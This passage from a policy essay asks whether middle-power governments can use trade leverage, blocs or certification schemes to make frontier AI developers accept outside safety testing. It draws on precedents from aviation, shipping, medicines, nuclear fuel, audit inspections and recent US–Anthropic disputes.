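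The FDA also has less power when patients need the product. In late 2022 its inspectors found torn and shredded quality records at a factory run by Intas, an Indian company that supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common cancer drug. Intas stopped production there. By the following spring, 70 per cent of the large cancer centres in one American survey were short of the drug, and the FDA was allowing imports of a Chinese version it had never approved. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the agency had let more than 20 foreign factories under import bans keep sending certain drugs, usually because it feared shortages.

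### Nuclear fuel and the exception for India

In nuclear trade, the supplier sets the conditions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries may export nuclear fuel and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, seal containers and monitor storage areas with cameras to check whether anyone has diverted enough material for a bomb, which the agency takes to be about eight kilograms of plutonium.

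India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export terms. In 1992 they decided to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

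Withholding supply has worked best against countries that also depend on the supplier for other things. In 1975 South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. The United States threatened to block financing for a power reactor and hinted that its security guarantee was at risk, and South Korea dropped the plan within months. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such threats mostly work before anyone carries them out. Countries that depend on the United States avoid starting a weapons programme, so those that end up under sanctions have the least to lose. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed would therefore underestimate the policy's effect.

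Matthew Fuhrmann is less positive about the bargain. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, because the help gave them relevant skills and materials. Miller later disputed this, arguing that civilian programmes also attract attention and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

India, which had its own reactors and some uranium, held out for 34 years. By 2008, however, a fuel shortage had cut its reactors' output to about half of capacity. That September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under strong American pressure, exempted India from its main condition. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and repeated its promise not to test weapons, but it kept the weapons it had. With imported fuel, average output at its plants rose to almost 80 per cent of capacity within four years.

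Supporters of nuclear trade with India could point out that more Indian reactors came under inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that other countries would learn to wait for suppliers to relax their conditions. The United States wanted India as a partner against China, and American, French and Russian companies wanted to sell it reactors. Australia, a major uranium exporter, had long refused to sell to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2014.

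### How AI compares

The table describes how each industry usually works, from the point of view of a government that imports the product.

| | Can outsiders inspect it? | Does the buyer have alternatives? | Does the home state support the standard? | Who depends more on the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes, but a full design review takes years | Two main makers of large jets | Usually | Foreign airlines on large markets; Boeing and Europe on each other |
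| Ships | Yes, usually within a day | Many shipowners | On paper, though some flag states enforce it poorly | The shipowner |
| Medicines | Partly, through factory visits, records and samples | Often, but not for every drug | Usually | The manufacturer, except in a shortage |
| Nuclear fuel | Yes, by measuring the material | A few suppliers with common terms | Yes, since the suppliers wrote it | The importer |
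| Frontier AI | Only partly | A few developers, plus open-weight models | Not reliably | Usually the importer |

Ship inspection is a poor guide to testing AI, because a port inspector can see that a lifeboat is broken but an evaluator can't see whether a model will break into a website next month. Drug inspection is closer, because a chemist who tests one pill learns little about the next million. The FDA therefore inspects the factory and its records, and an AI regulator could inspect a developer's tests and security in the same way. Like the FDA with Ranbaxy, the regulator would also have to find out whether records had been falsified.

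AI changes much faster than these products. EASA's review of the 737 MAX took about 33 person-years of expert work, for one aircraft that will fly for decades. If the 38 people in the EU AI Office's safety team did nothing else, they could do about one review of that size a year, and a developer might replace the model before they had finished.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because nobody can copy plutonium. If eight kilograms are missing from a store, someone has moved them or made a mistake in the records. But a developer can copy a model in minutes and leave the original in place.

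**Alternatives.** The United States could ignore Shell's threat in 1990 because other companies had tankers. But if a government's hospitals or tax office run on one developer's model and it can't replace that model quickly, it will be tempted to grant exemptions, as the FDA did for cisplatin. A government that wants to enforce a rule should therefore arrange a second supplier before it needs one. This is easier for ordinary office work, which many models can do, than for tasks that only the best model handles well.

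**Support from the home state.** When the FAA assesses a foreign regulator or a Dutch inspector detains a Panamanian ship, they usually enforce standards that the home state has accepted in a treaty, so that state has little basis for objecting that the rules are foreign. The biggest difference with AI is that no treaty sets detailed safety standards for frontier developers. A country that demands outside testing has to defend its own rule, and the US government can call it a trade barrier. Proposals to certify whole jurisdictions for AI, much as the FAA rates aviation regulators, would also need an agreed standard.

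The double-hull rule is the best reply to this, since the United States acted alone and an international rule followed. The analogy holds for demands that affect how a developer trains a model, because a developer can't easily retrain a model for each country, just as a shipowner can't easily rebuild a hull for each port. But the United States was a superpower and the largest customer. The EU's success after the *Prestige* is more encouraging for other governments, although the IMO had already accepted double hulls by then and the EU only needed it to move faster.

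**Dependence.** Mexico's airlines need American passengers far more than the United States needs Mexican airlines. Australia's position with OpenAI is closer to Mexico's position than to the United States'. Boeing and Europe depend on each other more equally, so the 737 MAX is the most useful precedent for the EU. Europe buys many of Boeing's planes, and EASA had engineers who could judge Boeing's work because it also certifies Airbus planes. The EU is a large customer for AI too, but it has no frontier AI developer comparable to Airbus, and its AI regulator has far less experience than EASA.

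The nuclear comparison largely reverses the argument about AI, because suppliers set the conditions and countries accepted inspectors to get fuel. In AI, most deployer states are in the buyers' position, and the supplier is an American developer or the US government, which could make access to a model depend on how a foreign customer uses it.

Countries are suppliers only when they have something a developer needs, such as unpublished health records. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so the exporter gets repeated chances to check how the importer behaves. A country that supplies data gets the same chances only if the developer keeps needing new records.

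India got better terms by waiting, which is in some ways encouraging for importers. It could wait because it had its own reactors and uranium, and because it was large enough that its suppliers wanted other things from it. A country that runs an adequate open-weight model on its own servers would also be able to wait, though less easily. But India used its position to escape some of the inspections that suppliers wanted, while deployer states would use theirs to impose inspections on a supplier.

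## Retaliation and the power to withhold models

When a deployer state sets conditions for AI developers, the developers' home state can retaliate. The United States can put tariffs on the deployer state's exports and stop American companies from supplying their best models. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will add to their problems.

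### Leicht's objection

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht advises AI safety campaigners to stop trying to influence American development through other countries' laws. He accepts that a condition of sale can amount to a rule about development if the market is vital to developers and making a separate product for it isn't feasible. But he thinks governments can no longer enforce such conditions.

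One reason is weak enforcement. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice an effective tool, but he expects the US government to help any developer that finds part of it too burdensome. He also doubts that the EU's rules add much to SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic don't test his prediction about US help, because answering them takes a developer little effort. The test will come when the European Commission orders an expensive change. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million in a competition case, only weeks after President Trump had threatened tariffs over taxes on American technology companies. This gives some reason to think it might order such a change despite US pressure.

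Leicht also thinks AI now gets too much attention for governments to make rules quietly. In his account, a law that uses a consumer market to influence foreign companies works best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle the details before politicians take an interest. Companies then build their compliance systems around the law, which makes it hard to reverse. The GDPR may have succeeded this way. The best reply is that attention can also help a government. Australia announced its duties for frontier developers after the Medicare breach had become a public scandal, and a prime minister who has promised voters action loses more by backing down. But the same publicity makes it harder for Washington to give way.

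Leicht's third concern is damage to safety work in the United States, where opponents can dismiss a proposal as "European-style". He adds that campaigners who announce a plan to constrain America from abroad make treaties harder to get. The association with Europe may have reduced support for this work, but California and New York still passed laws on frontier models, and the Trump administration moved towards testing before release. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary scheme giving the government access to certain models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Both states dropped outside testing from their bills, which Leicht could cite in his favour, but nobody has shown whether the association with Europe was a reason.

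Finally, Leicht thinks such campaigns lose influence in middle powers because they ask governments to use scarce bargaining power for a benefit to the whole world. This is a good objection to a demand that protects everyone equally, since each country would prefer that another use its bargaining power. The objection is weaker after the Medicare breach, because Australia now has its own reasons to care how OpenAI confines its agents. Leicht also thinks middle powers might influence development again if they first became stronger.

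### Threats and tariffs

The main American tool for retaliation is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government investigate foreign practices that burden American business and respond with tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Orrick's *U.S. Imposes Far-Reaching Section 301 Tariffs* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials described new Section 301 investigations as a way to replace them. These investigations can take several months, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), so a country now has more warning of tariffs.

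Washington has made many threats over foreign digital rules since 2025 and carried out fewer of them:

| Date | Action | Threat or measure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Review of foreign digital taxes and two EU laws on online platforms | Order to officials |
| December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European companies such as Siemens and Spotify | Threat |
| June 2026 | 100 per cent tariffs on countries that tax digital services | Threat |
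| July 2026 | 25 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly over digital trade | Measure |
| July 2026 | Tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on dozens of economies, over forced labour | Measure, not about digital rules |
| July 2026 | Investigation of the EU and high tariffs, over fines on technology companies | Threat |
| November 2026 | "Tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad | Threat |

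Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) describes the February review, and Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* describes the December threat. The tariff on Brazil is the only measure in the table with digital rules among its stated grounds. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, lists the other grounds, which include deforestation, ethanol and corruption, so it is hard to say what tariff Brazil would have faced for its digital rules alone.

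The EU has mostly held out. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the June threat came a day after the EU had ratified a trade deal, and that Brussels refused to back down. The fine on Google followed on 23 July. The next day Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said he would open an investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). South Korea conceded more. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, notes that the country's trade deal includes a promise that American companies won't face discrimination in digital services policy. A rule for frontier developers could easily prompt a complaint under such a promise, since nearly all the companies covered by the rule would be American or Chinese.

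Retaliation can also hurt businesses that have nothing to do with technology, as the trade specialist Yan Guangpu tells Feng (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. In the earlier example, a small country lost $500 million a year if Anthropic alone refused its terms. If the government also saw a 30 per cent chance of an American tariff that would cost its exporters $1 billion a year, carrying out its threat against Anthropic would cost the country $800 million a year on average. The government would still go ahead if it valued its safety demand at $1 billion, but not if it valued the demand at $700 million.

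A testing rule might provoke less retaliation than this record suggests. The American threats over digital rules concerned taxes, fines and platform competition, which take money or customers from American companies. Testing would burden them less, and the US government also wants some testing. But American opponents of foreign digital rules also worry that other countries will copy them. In June 2026, ITIF (2026) recommended threatening a Section 301 case against the EU's Digital Markets Act, partly because it encourages similar laws elsewhere. A small country's testing rule could attract more American attention than the size of its market would justify if US officials expected other countries to copy it.

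### Who got access to Mythos

A developer can withhold a frontier model simply by not opening an account for the customer. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In *Cut Off*, Leicht describes officials in allied capitals reading the list of partners and finding only American corporations.

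When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the expansion would have brought the total to roughly 120. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among them. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also due to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Each new organisation first had to meet security requirements, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries*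 (2026), so the developer was imposing a trust requirement on its customers.

The US government then quickly reversed this. On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, for everyone else. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

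The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Even so, the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to important new models and to provide staff to help with testing and computing power for government research. Some of these promises continued earlier work, and Anthropic might have added the filter anyway. Still, within three weeks of a dispute with its home state, Anthropic had changed its product for users everywhere and promised more testing before release, which is more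 than any deployer state has obtained so quickly.

Before the models returned, Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the suspension of Fable 5 hadn't put allies at a disadvantage because Americans had lost it too. That was largely luck, since the order applied only to foreigners and a company that could check nationality would have kept serving Americans. When access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, a group of American organisations got it first.

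At the start of July, the European Commission was asking Anthropic for access to Mythos and making do with an OpenAI cybersecurity model, a month before it gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

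An American order can also stop foreign governments from inspecting a model. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the June order presumably applied to British officials too. If the order had stayed in force, a country that required independent evaluation by its own experts would have been asking Anthropic to break American law.

Leicht expects access to become scarcer because developers will hold back dangerous models and restrict customers who might use a model's answers to train a cheaper competitor, a technique called distillation. Developers are also short of computing power, so a large market matters less than it did with office software, which costs Microsoft almost nothing to copy.

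Leicht's main remedy is for countries to offer data centres in return for access to models. A country would provide land and electricity, and the developer would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. The developer would then have a reason to lobby against the US government if it tried to interfere. Leicht thinks a country that could bring a gigawatt of capacity online within one to two years could probably make such a deal. He would rather countries negotiate with companies than with the US government, which brought food safety standards into talks over a technology agreement with Britain.

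In November 2026, Trump threatened to tax US companies that build data centres overseas and said he wouldn't allow a planned data centre in Finland to proceed (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He admitted that he hadn't yet told his own officials about the tax, and he didn't say how it would work or when it would start. That uncertainty alone could make a developer hesitate over a building it expects to use for decades. Even if deals that trade electricity for access survive, a government can't use the same electricity again to demand better testing.

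### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country loses by refusing a frontier model depends on how good the alternatives are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". It describes four scenarios, based on whether the gap is large or small and whether AI progress is fast or slow.

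The paper names the four scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few companies have systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States has the motive and the means to ration them. Tiered Access presumably combines a large gap with slow progress, Transform or Die a small gap with fast progress, and Adopt for Advantage a small gap with slow progress. Winter-Levy and colleagues add that the world may move from one scenario to another, and that fast progress driven by computing power would probably widen the gap.

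The gap matters more than the speed for a government that wants to influence developers. If the gap is small, the government can refuse a model without much harm to its own businesses. In Chokepoint World, refusing a model would be ruinous, so a developer would have little reason to believe a government's threat to do so, even though a careless developer could do the most damage in that world.

The paper recommends finding a position in the AI supply chain that the United States needs, which would help in almost every scenario. The obvious example is ASML, a Dutch company that Chatham House describes as the only provider of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them frontier AI. It concedes that this is far from what governments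 would now consider, and Leicht calls using such leverage "economically suicidal". ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over their export. Such a large threat might be believable if a country were about to lose frontier AI altogether, but it would hardly be believable if the country only wanted a better safety test.

### Open-weight and jointly built models

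A country denied frontier models could still use open-weight ones. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the American frontier. In the earlier example, users in a small country gained $5 billion a year from Anthropic's models. If a downloaded model would give them $4 billion, a refusal by every frontier developer would cost the country $1 billion a year instead of $5 billion. Anthropic's own tests suggest that open-weight models can be substitutes for some tasks, since Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report.

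A few months can still matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where defenders need to find a flaw before attackers do. The supply of new open models could also shrink. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) predicts that security agencies will press developers not to release the weights of dangerous models. Leicht adds that some developers stay close to the frontier through distillation, which becomes harder if frontier companies restrict access to their models. Copies that users had already downloaded would fall further behind the frontier each year.

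Switching to an open-weight model may also fail to improve how any developer is governed. Suppose a government rejects an American model because the developer won't allow outside testing, and its ministries download a Chinese open-weight model instead. The American company has lost a customer, and the ministries now rely on a developer that may have allowed no more testing than the first. The government can at least test its own copy as often as it likes.

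Middle powers could instead build a frontier model together, which Abecassis and colleagues think is feasible if they pool their computing power, researchers and data. They estimate that the leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left those countries long ago and now work for American companies.

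Leicht's estimate is much higher, at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. It covers a whole programme that could reach the frontier, including data centres and staff, while the lower figures cover a single training run and its computers. He told 80,000 Hours that a group of rich democracies could afford this, but that probably no finance ministry would agree to pay, because the project would have no clear customers and the United States could press the group's members to stop. He also rejects the cheaper plan of an open model that stays four months behind the frontier, because American companies would have only four months to profit from each advance and every dangerous ability would soon be available to everyone.

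A joint model would do more for governance than an open Chinese one, because its owners could decide how to test it and would learn to judge other developers' tests. Airbus helped Europe judge Boeing's work in much the same way. But a joint model would strengthen a threat to refuse American products only once it was good enough to use, and nobody has started to build one at this scale.

### How China came to allow audit inspections

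A home state's opposition isn't always final. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of every company listed in the United States, including foreign companies. For more than a decade, China refused to let the board fully inspect auditors there, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A Chinese law that took effect in 2020 also barred companies from giving foreign regulators documents about their securities business without official approval.

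Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the board couldn't inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, regulators had to ban trading in the company's shares. The count began with 2021. In August 2022, with more than 200 Chinese companies at risk, China signed an agreement to allow inspections. The board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, and in December it announced that it had complete access for the first time. The inspectors examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

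Several things made the threat effective. Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and China's economy was weak that year. The law set a deadline and gave officials little room to postpone the penalty, so China could expect the United States to impose it. American investors would have lost money, but they could have exchanged shares in some of the largest companies for ones listed in Hong Kong. The demand was also hard to portray as an attack on China, because the board already inspected auditors in dozens of other countries.

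China also limited what it gave up. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure kept inspectors from reviewing future audits of some sensitive businesses. The agreement covered only auditors of companies listed in the United States, so it was closer to a local version than to a change in how China supervises accounting.

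Few of these conditions hold for AI. The EU has a market that developers want, but it has postponed parts of its AI Act, and a frontier model would be harder for European businesses to replace than a share is for an investor. There is no AI inspection standard that dozens of countries already accept. The United States can also retaliate against Europe more effectively than China could against the United States in 2022. But American law doesn't normally forbid foreign testing, as Britain's work on Fable 5 shows, so a government would usually face fewer obstacles than the audit board did.

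Deployer states could copy two features of the audit case. First, a law could end a developer's right to sell after a fixed period without an inspection, unless the legislature voted to extend it. This threat would be more believable than one that depends on an official's decision. Second, the audit agreement gave inspectors access to complete files, but made some personal information view-only. A developer could similarly let foreign evaluators test a model on its own premises without taking a copy. This would address American concerns about theft, but not about what the evaluators might learn from a model that can find flaws in American military software.

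## What states ask for, and whether they can ask together

The American audit law required reliable accounts, which investors in any country would want. A government with similar leverage over an AI developer might ask for something much less useful to other countries, such as a data centre, control over what a chatbot writes about the president, access to users' messages, or a model with fewer limits on police and military use.

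These demands compete with safety because they mainly benefit the country or government that makes them. A data centre brings jobs to one country, and ministers can take credit for it before an election. Content control and access to messages help the government itself. Better testing by developers in California protects people everywhere, but voters don't notice the accidents it prevents. Advisers to middle powers often have priorities other than safety too. Chatham House, for example, suggests that middle powers offer frontier developers specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

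### China's registration rules

China has required something close to pre-release testing since August 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that encourages people to subvert state power.

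Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar in Europe, but the list begins with political content.

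By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered in China. This is good evidence that a government can get many developers to test their models before release. Australia's planned evaluations would use much the same process with different questions. China's registrations are poor evidence of leverage over foreign developers, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there. Apple, which sells phones in China, arranged to use Alibaba's models for its Chinese AI features, so even the model in this local version comes from a local company.

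Some of the content control spread abroad anyway. DeepSeek released its R1 model as open weights in January 2025, and copies running outside China still avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A month later, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer them. So China's rules probably affected a product worldwide even though China hadn't asked for that, but anyone with the skill to retrain the model could undo the effect.

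### India's dispute with BlackBerry

After the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai, Indian security agencies worried that militants would use encrypted messages on BlackBerry phones. In August 2010 the government threatened to shut down BlackBerry services unless the Canadian company that ran them, then called Research In Motion, let the agencies read messages and corporate email. BlackBerry had about a million customers in India.

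In early 2011, BlackBerry gave India's agencies a way to read messages from its chat service, but it refused access to corporate email, explaining that its business customers held the encryption keys and it had no copy. The government extended its deadline several times. By 2013 the two sides had settled on a system for intercepting chat messages, consumer email and web browsing, and India had dropped its demand for corporate email.

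India therefore got what BlackBerry could provide in one country, but not a change to the design that banks and governments everywhere were paying for. Pakistan made a similar demand in 2015, and BlackBerry announced that it would leave. It stayed after Pakistan dropped the demand at the end of December.

Democracies with strong privacy laws make such demands too. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users abroad. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. American officials objected, and announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, newspapers were reporting a new order that covered only British users.

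These disputes give developers a legitimate reason to be wary even of a good safety rule. If a regulator makes a company keep complete logs so that auditors can investigate incidents, the police may ask for the same logs. A safety law could reduce this risk by covering records of the company's own tests and agents, and by barring other agencies from using what auditors collect.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

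In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. The department then pressed Anthropic to drop both limits.

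The department argued that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. Its officials added that they did not want to do either of the things Anthropic feared, and that a commander in a crisis can't wait for a company's permission. Anthropic replied that frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also thought surveillance law was outdated. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. As far as the company knew, its two limits had never delayed a mission.

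Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February, threatening to declare it a supply-chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day and said its contract ruled out similar uses. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

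The department had a good argument about democratic control. Deployer states make a similar one when they tell developers that a parliament, not a company, should decide what risks the public takes. The department's threats to Anthropic's business with other defence contractors are harder to defend. They were unnecessary, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, as the department did within hours.

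The dispute is a warning to other countries that a home state may use its power to weaken a developer's safeguards. The safeguards were also narrow. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so neither side's terms would have protected Australians. If Australia wanted that protection, it would have to ask a developer to refuse the US military.

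International talks offer little help with this. The REAIM summits on military AI, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, produced a set of principles in 2026. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, points out that the principles aren't legally binding and that the absence of major powers limits their influence.

### Why countries make separate deals

If several governments want safer development, they have more to withhold when they act together, because a developer that refuses their demand loses all their markets at once. In the earlier example, changing practice everywhere cost Anthropic $1 billion a year. If a local version is impractical and each country provides 2 per cent of the company's revenue, five countries are just enough to make the change cheaper than leaving their markets.

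Now suppose ten such countries demand outside testing, and each values the change at $500 million a year. Holding out costs a country $200 million a year in disruption and the risk of American tariffs. A country that drops the demand gets discounts and investment worth $100 million. All these figures are invented. The table shows what one country gains each year:

| | Enough others hold out | Too few others hold out |
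|---|---|---|
| The country holds out | $300 million | –$200 million |
| The country makes a separate deal | $600 million | $100 million |

The separate deal is worth $300 million more to a country whatever the others do, because better testing protects the country even if it didn't help secure that testing. If all ten countries reason this way, the demand fails and each gets $100 million instead of the $300 million it would have had if they had stayed together. Economists call this a collective action problem.

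In a smaller bloc of exactly five members, the demand fails if anyone leaves, so each member compares $300 million from holding out with $100 million from a deal. Anthropic couldn't afford to tempt one away, because it would save less than $200 million and still lose about $800 million a year from leaving the other four markets. The US government could do it by raising one member's cost of holding out above $400 million, at which point that member would do better to leave.

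A bloc can make membership more attractive by reserving some benefits for members, such as early warnings of incidents, detailed evaluation results or a shared team of inspectors. EU law also largely prevents members from making separate deals. They have handed trade policy to common institutions, so Germany can't offer OpenAI a private exemption from the AI Act in return for a data centre. Other middle powers have no comparable arrangement.

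Not everyone advises middle powers to act together. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Only sharing sovereignty requires countries to act together. Chatham House considers alignment with the United States or China the most coherent choice for many middle powers. An aligned country would find it very hard to join a demand that its superpower partner opposed.

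### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to make countries enforce a common rule. They borrowed from aviation and shipping, where states that fail international standards can lose access to foreign airports and ports. Their plan works as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for AI and create national regulators to apply them.
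2. A new International AI Organization checks whether each jurisdiction has adopted the standards and can enforce them. It certifies jurisdictions, while national regulators deal with the companies.
3. Members refuse to import goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
4. Members can also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions.
5. After a transition period, a country must have these trade restrictions in its own law to be certified.

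Under one possible standard, the national regulator would license every model trained with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would also license the larger developers and data centres. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent them to an unlicensed developer.

Leaving inspection to national regulators would let the United States and China keep foreign officials out of their laboratories, as both want to do. Small countries that can't afford a regulator could ask the international body to monitor companies for them. The most advanced AI states might also have reserved seats on its board, as leading nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

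The last step is meant to solve the collective action problem. Normally a government needs the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each government hopes another will do it. Under this plan, every member's law already requires enforcement, so a government would have to make an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. That doesn't prove that trade penalties caused this, because countries may agree to such penalties only when they already mean to comply.

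The threat of losing a certificate would also affect countries unequally. A country with a large AI industry could lose its export markets, but one that imports nearly all its AI has few such exports to lose, and most middle powers are in roughly this position. These importers would have more reason to stay if the members controlled something they needed, such as chips, but that would require the United States or a few important chipmaking economies to join.

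Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version would be harder to launch, and that if one key market left, others might follow. They also assumed in 2023 that leading AI states had begun to regulate development, but the United States still has no federal licensing system for frontier models. If middle powers started the scheme without the United States, they would have to treat it as uncertified and ban American AI, which many of their own businesses depend on.

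The ban on goods that "embody" AI is also a difficulty because, taken literally, it could cover a car whose engineers used Claude to write the braking software. A ban on the models themselves would be much easier to enforce and would still hurt a developer whose home state was uncertified. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could begin and admit others later. Such a group would also give its members an alternative if wider talks stalled.

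### An agreement that starts at 20 per cent

A more drastic proposal from 2025 would bind middle powers to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and imports of AI services from non-members. If a country continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

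The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, governments could sign without losing anything or provoking a superpower. This would protect them from the worst outcome in the table above, which is to hold out almost alone.

The EU and India could meet both conditions by themselves. The EU has roughly 18 per cent of world GDP and India 3 or 4 per cent, and together they have about 23 per cent of the world's people. Without India, the population condition is the harder one to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea have nearly 30 per cent of GDP but less than 10 per cent of the population, so they would also need several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

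The member states' large population may make the agreement more legitimate, but it adds little pressure on a developer, which would lose only the revenue from customers in those states. The agreement's goal also goes far beyond outside testing. A frontier developer that had to stop improving its models could lose most of its expected future profits, and few markets are worth that much. This is presumably why the proposal relies on sanctions against states, with force as a last resort.

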